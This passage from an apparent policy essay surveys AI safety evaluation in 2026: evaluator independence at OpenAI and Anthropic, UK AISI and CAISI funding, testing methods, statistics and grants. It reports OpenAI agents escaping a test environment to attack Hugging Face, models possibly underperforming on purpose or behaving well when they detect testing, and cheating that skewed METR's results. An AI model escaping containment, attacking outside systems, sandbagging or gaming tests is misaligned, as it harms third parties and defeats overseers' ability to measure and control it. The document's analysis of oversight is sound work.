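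Incentives may also have contributed, since a company competing with others has an obvious reason to run a dangerous test before it has finished checking its containment. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

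Basic knowledge was also missing, because nobody could reliably predict which models would attack systems outside their assigned task. Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident happened well before outsiders normally test a model. More research might have led OpenAI to expect the attack, but proper isolation would have stopped it even if nobody had expected it.

### Who can suppress a bad result

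METR's report on Sol begins with a warning about METR's independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

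Companies have also paid for benchmarks they compete on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI said it did not train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this.

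After the July incidents, the companies promised to give outsiders more power. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of controls and audits, including an internal team to check that safeguards work and an independent external review.

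In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. The strongest objection is that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

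### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company, and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

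Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better than those for METR's June report on Sol. Anthropic gives some other evaluators less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

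OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

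The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Under these rules, a company can still withhold a damaging fact but will find it harder to hide that it has withheld something.

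Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper who now runs the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR report, adds that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

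The accord has moved more slowly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced when it met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. None of this is legally binding, and the companies choose their own auditors.

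Companies and donors provide the money and access for these arrangements, so private parties can evidently improve independence without a public research programme. But they did so only after a public scandal and under political pressure. The auditors will also need standards to audit against. Financial auditors use detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, while OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. In October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

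## AI safety evaluation by government institutes and grants

The outside evaluators and auditors whom AI companies have agreed to let in still lack standards. Since 2023, several governments have been paying people to develop standards. These governments fund tests of particular models, basic research grants, and software and guidance that any tester can use. A government could test many models and still learn little about what the results mean, so the size of its AI safety budget doesn't show how much it spends on evaluation science.

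### What Britain and the United States spend

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 and became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. This is about 0.4 percent of the department's planned research spending. The National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's physical standards of measurement, gets more than twice as much.

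In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, for testing, research and technical standards, without specifying a period. Spread over four years, it would raise the yearly budget by half. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had asked for an increase. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. This lobbying suggests that the industry does not fear UK AISI, though the institute has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

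The American testing centre is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

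These figures cover whole organisations, whose staff test models, write software and guidance, and do research. Government budgets for research grants are easier to identify, at least in Britain.

### How UK AISI tests a model

UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies give the institute access to some models before release. The institute described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote about a year after opening.

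The institute's cheapest tests are sets of questions. Experts write a marking guide, another AI model marks the answers, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. The institute also asks experts to probe a model by hand. Some follow a script, such as the steps of a particular crime, while others give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The slowest tests are uplift studies.

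To test whether a model can carry out cyber attacks, staff often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises are easy to score automatically. But UK AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was a poor guide to the danger in others.

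Capturing a single flag also doesn't test whether a model can plan a long attack, so UK AISI built simulated company networks. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a network that required 32 steps to take over. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

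With ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test is therefore good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, but not that it could succeed against a company with a competent security team.

UK AISI can't give every model its most thorough tests, especially when a company plans to release one soon. It therefore proposed three levels of testing:

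| Level | What the testers do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days |
| Standard | Work by hand to get the best from the model, with some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert probing, and perhaps an uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next. The weak point is a dangerous model that passes the light tests. Suppose those tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and the thorough tests catch 90 percent of the ones passed on to them. Together they catch

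0.80 × 0.90 = 72 percent

Improving the thorough tests could never raise this above 80 percent, because testers would not run them on the models that the light tests had missed. UK AISI called it an open scientific question how well results at one level predict results at a higher one. This is a question for use-inspired basic research, and every organisation that tests AI would benefit from the answer.

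Testers also have to work out how much of a model's ability they have seen. They try different instructions, connect the model to other software, or train it further on similar tasks. If the model still fails, it may be incapable, it may be failing on purpose, or the testers may not have found the right approach. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the limit of what a determined attacker could get from a model.

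For such reasons, staff at the UK AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a model as safe. They made that judgment before the institute took its current name in 2025, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that it is still true. METR's measurement depended so heavily on how the testers treated cheating that nobody could base a certificate on it.

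### Software that other testers adopted

UK AISI has influenced other testers most clearly through Inspect, the software it wrote to run its own evaluations. Inspect gives a model its instructions, connects it to tools, records what the model does and manages the scoring. Anyone can use and modify it for free. Sharing software helps make results reliable because two laboratories running the same test have fewer accidental differences that could make their scores disagree.

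METR had already built and published similar software, called Vivaria, so private money was enough to create such a tool. But METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026. Maintaining software that competitors can use for free is the sort of work that Arrow expected private organisations to neglect, so it makes sense for a government to do it. Inspect does little to make tests valid, however, since it can run a badly designed test as easily as a good one.

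The American centre has been working on another shared problem, secrecy. A company may refuse to share its model, and the owner of a good test set may refuse to share the questions. In March 2026 NIST described a project with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software that lets researchers study data without receiving a copy. They hope to run evaluations that protect both sides' secrets and still satisfy scientists. NIST's July 2026 testing platform addresses the same problem by having government staff hold both the data and the models.

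### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's largest research grant fund is the Alignment Project, which began in 2025. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of it overlaps with evaluation, since researchers have to measure whether a method worked, but much of it is about changing models rather than testing them, so only part of the fund counts as spending on evaluation science.

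The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The average is about £450,000 per project, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

Taxpayers provided only part of the money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charitable funders also supported the project. These contributions are consistent with Arrow's argument, which implies that private funding will be too low but not absent. They also show that a government can bring competitors together to pay for research that each might have been reluctant to fund alone.

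UK AISI has a conflict of interest because it tests models from some of the companies that help pay for its grants. Having many funders should limit what any one of them can demand. The project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, but also university researchers and the head of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, argued that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. A fund with many recipients is better suited to that than a company laboratory.

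In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It is hard to hire a research team when a promised funding round may not happen.

Other countries have joined the British fund. Canada, which committed C$50 million over five years to its own AI Safety Institute in 2024, is a partner through that institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Australia's government institute is also a partner. Joint funding lets a small country support a large research programme, but it also makes these countries vulnerable to changes in Britain's plans.

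### An American centre with $10 million and no permanent director

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The Associated Press reports that the government hired the centre's director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

The centre then stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In September 2025 it had published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may have been correct, but it also suited a department that promotes American technology. The missing reports matter more for American models, because without them outsiders can't judge whether the centre is as frank about those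 models as it was about DeepSeek's.

Limited funding is part of the difficulty. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that it could use more. He said that people who can test these models can easily earn more at private companies, and that he wanted to recruit some of them for short periods of government service.

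A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. A House committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. A budget of $100 million would be ten times the centre's present one, but still small next to what AI companies spend.

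### Should the centre report to the White House?

In October 2026 news reports described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the three would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former government officials told Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

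A White House official defended the change on practical grounds, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The centre helps test models before release, when a warning that arrives a week late may be useless. Supporters also think that powerful patrons could bring the small centre prominence and perhaps a larger budget. Its budget was $10 million for years, which suggests that distance from the White House has not brought it much money.

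Critics worry that political officials will alter or withhold results to please the technology industry. President Trump wants the United States to dominate AI and has largely left companies to police themselves. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security issue, which gives it a reason for secrecy and leads it to neglect harms to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the evaluations.

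The critics have the stronger argument on publication. An adviser can warn the president quickly without gaining the power to decide what everyone else may read. NACA's governing committee included the heads of Army and Navy aviation, yet NACA sent its reports to anyone who asked. The Atomic Energy Commission is a worse precedent, because it had to judge the technology it was promoting. Moving CAISI would recreate some of that conflict, but CAISI already faces a similar one where it is, because the Commerce Department also promotes American AI. Requiring the centre to publish its methods and results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would do more for its independence than moving it.

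Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testers are for if companies also set up their own evaluation teams and hire outsiders. One answer is that a company can't dismiss a government tester the way it can dismiss evaluators it hires. That advantage is smaller if the tester has no legal right of access, because the company can then refuse to let it test a model early.

### Guidance on benchmarks and uplift studies

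NIST is also writing guidance on measurement for AI evaluators. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in early 2026, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

One of NIST's concerns is that people claim more than a test has measured. For example, a benchmark may record how often a model answers mathematics problems correctly, and its maker may then claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. NIST lists it as an open question how evaluators can establish that a test measures the ability they claim it does. It also asks how a test could separate a model's average behaviour from its worst behaviour, which is often what matters for safety.

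NIST has made more progress on statistics. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a publication that separates two quantities people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which that set came.

Say a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, with no uncertainty at all. To estimate its generalised accuracy, a tester has to allow for the luck of which questions were in the set. If they were a random sample, the standard error is

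√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 4 percentage points

and the model would probably score between 72 and 88 percent on all such questions. A rival that scores 84 has won on this benchmark, but it may be no better in general.

NIST recommends that evaluators consider a family of statistical models that can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. A simple version is

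ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + q

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the system's ability and q is how easy the question is. With an ability of 1, a system has a 73 percent chance on a question with q = 0 and a 27 percent chance on one with q = −2. This is close to the mathematics behind METR's time horizons. It uses the data more fully than a plain average does, provided that the tester has chosen the right model. It still can't tell anyone whether the questions have much to do with harm.

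On 24 November 2026 the centre published a draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.

Guidance would be useful because an uplift study can go wrong in ways that a drug trial usually doesn't. A patient in a control group can't easily obtain an experimental drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Imagine a task that 20 percent of people complete without AI and 40 percent complete with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, that group's success rate becomes

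0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 percent

The measured benefit falls from 20 points to 15, so the researchers need about 90 percent more participants to detect it equally well. Meanwhile, the companies may replace the model the researchers are testing.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed the methods of uplift studies six months before the NIST draft. The ten researchers who wrote it came from RAND and six universities, and one of them, Shen Zhou Hong, had led the biology trial with 153 novices. People outside government had therefore done both a large trial and a study of the method before NIST asked for comments. NIST is more likely to contribute a common procedure that funders and regulators can cite, as engineers cited the boiler code.

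### American research grants and AI Forge

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme on AI safety. It offered $20 million, part of which came from the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. As in Britain, donors helped pay for what looked like a government programme. The programme covered the safety of systems that learn, including robots and other machines, and was not specifically about evaluating frontier models.

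AI Forge, the programme whose June 2026 guide gave one of the main arguments for public funding, comes closer to evaluation science. DARPA runs it with NSF and the American testing centre. According to NSF, a forum of people from industry, universities and government will choose and pay for research led by universities, and a non-profit will administer it. University teams are to get access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. Without that access, a grant would leave them studying whatever the companies had already released. DARPA's guide does not give a budget.

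One of the programme's research challenges is to design tests that predict what an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) will do in real use. DARPA wants researchers to interfere with the agent during a test, for example by suddenly changing its surroundings, and to look for deception and for goals that drift over time. It also wants estimates of both rare disasters and average performance.

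Simple repetition can't provide those estimates. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, since at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 = 0.05

An agent that performs a million tasks a day might then cause up to 3,000 disasters a day, despite a perfect test record. Nuclear engineers got around a similar problem by counting the failures of pumps and power supplies. Nobody knows how to break an AI agent into parts whose failures can be counted and combined. Finding out would be basic research, and a company would have trouble keeping the benefits to itself.

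DARPA published another challenge, on secure enclosures for agents that may not be trustworthy. A month later, people learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The timing suggests that public agencies had identified the right problem, but too late to help.

DARPA settled on its list of problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Their needs are real, but a drawback is that nobody comparable represented patients or schoolchildren. The Orange Book showed how far a military customer can steer a field towards its own problems. Still, a test that predicts how an agent will behave would be useful well beyond the armed forces.

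### What public money has added so far

Private groups invented many of the tests now in use, so AI safety evaluation evidently didn't need public money to get started. Governments have added free software that METR preferred to its own, difficult cyber tests, a research fund that rivals were willing to join, and statistical advice from an agency with no model to sell. Government testers can also use secret information about how real attackers work, which a private evaluator would struggle to get. These contributions support the claim that public funding improves the science.

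Governments have been less successful with the hardest questions. No public institute has found a dependable way to tell whether a model is behaving well because it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI's testers don't know how well a quick test can replace a thorough one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that agent testing still has no standard process, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. If an agent books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, a tester who checks only the booking will miss it.

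Governments have funded very little basic research on these questions, so the results so far are weak evidence of whether it can answer them. UK AISI is three years old and spends much of its effort on testing. The Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, and AI Forge is even newer.

Britain may soon collect some of the missing evidence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. If the unit shares its records, evaluators could check whether the models that caused incidents had done badly on tests beforehand. American car insurers found a gap in their crash tests in a similar way, by studying fatal crashes.

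That kind of checking takes years, so short grants suit it badly. A team with two or three years of money has a good reason to build a new benchmark, publish a paper about it and move on. Someone then has to replace leaked questions, repair the software and track what happens after models go into use, but few grants reward that work. The model under study may also become unavailable before the grant ends. NACA needed more than twenty years to get from its first flight tests to useful requirements, and NIST can compare face recognition programs across years because it has kept the tests running.

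Short grants have advantages in a fast-moving field. A funder can drop an idea that isn't working, and newcomers can try something that an established institute would reject. AI Forge's managers plan to revise their list of challenges every six months, which would be difficult if they had committed to ten-year grants. A sensible division would be to use short grants to explore new methods and a permanent body to maintain and check the ones that work. That body would need a stable identity, enough funding and its own leadership. CAISSI, in its various forms, has existed for about three years. It has had three names, its small budget has not changed, and it has had no director of its own since this summer.
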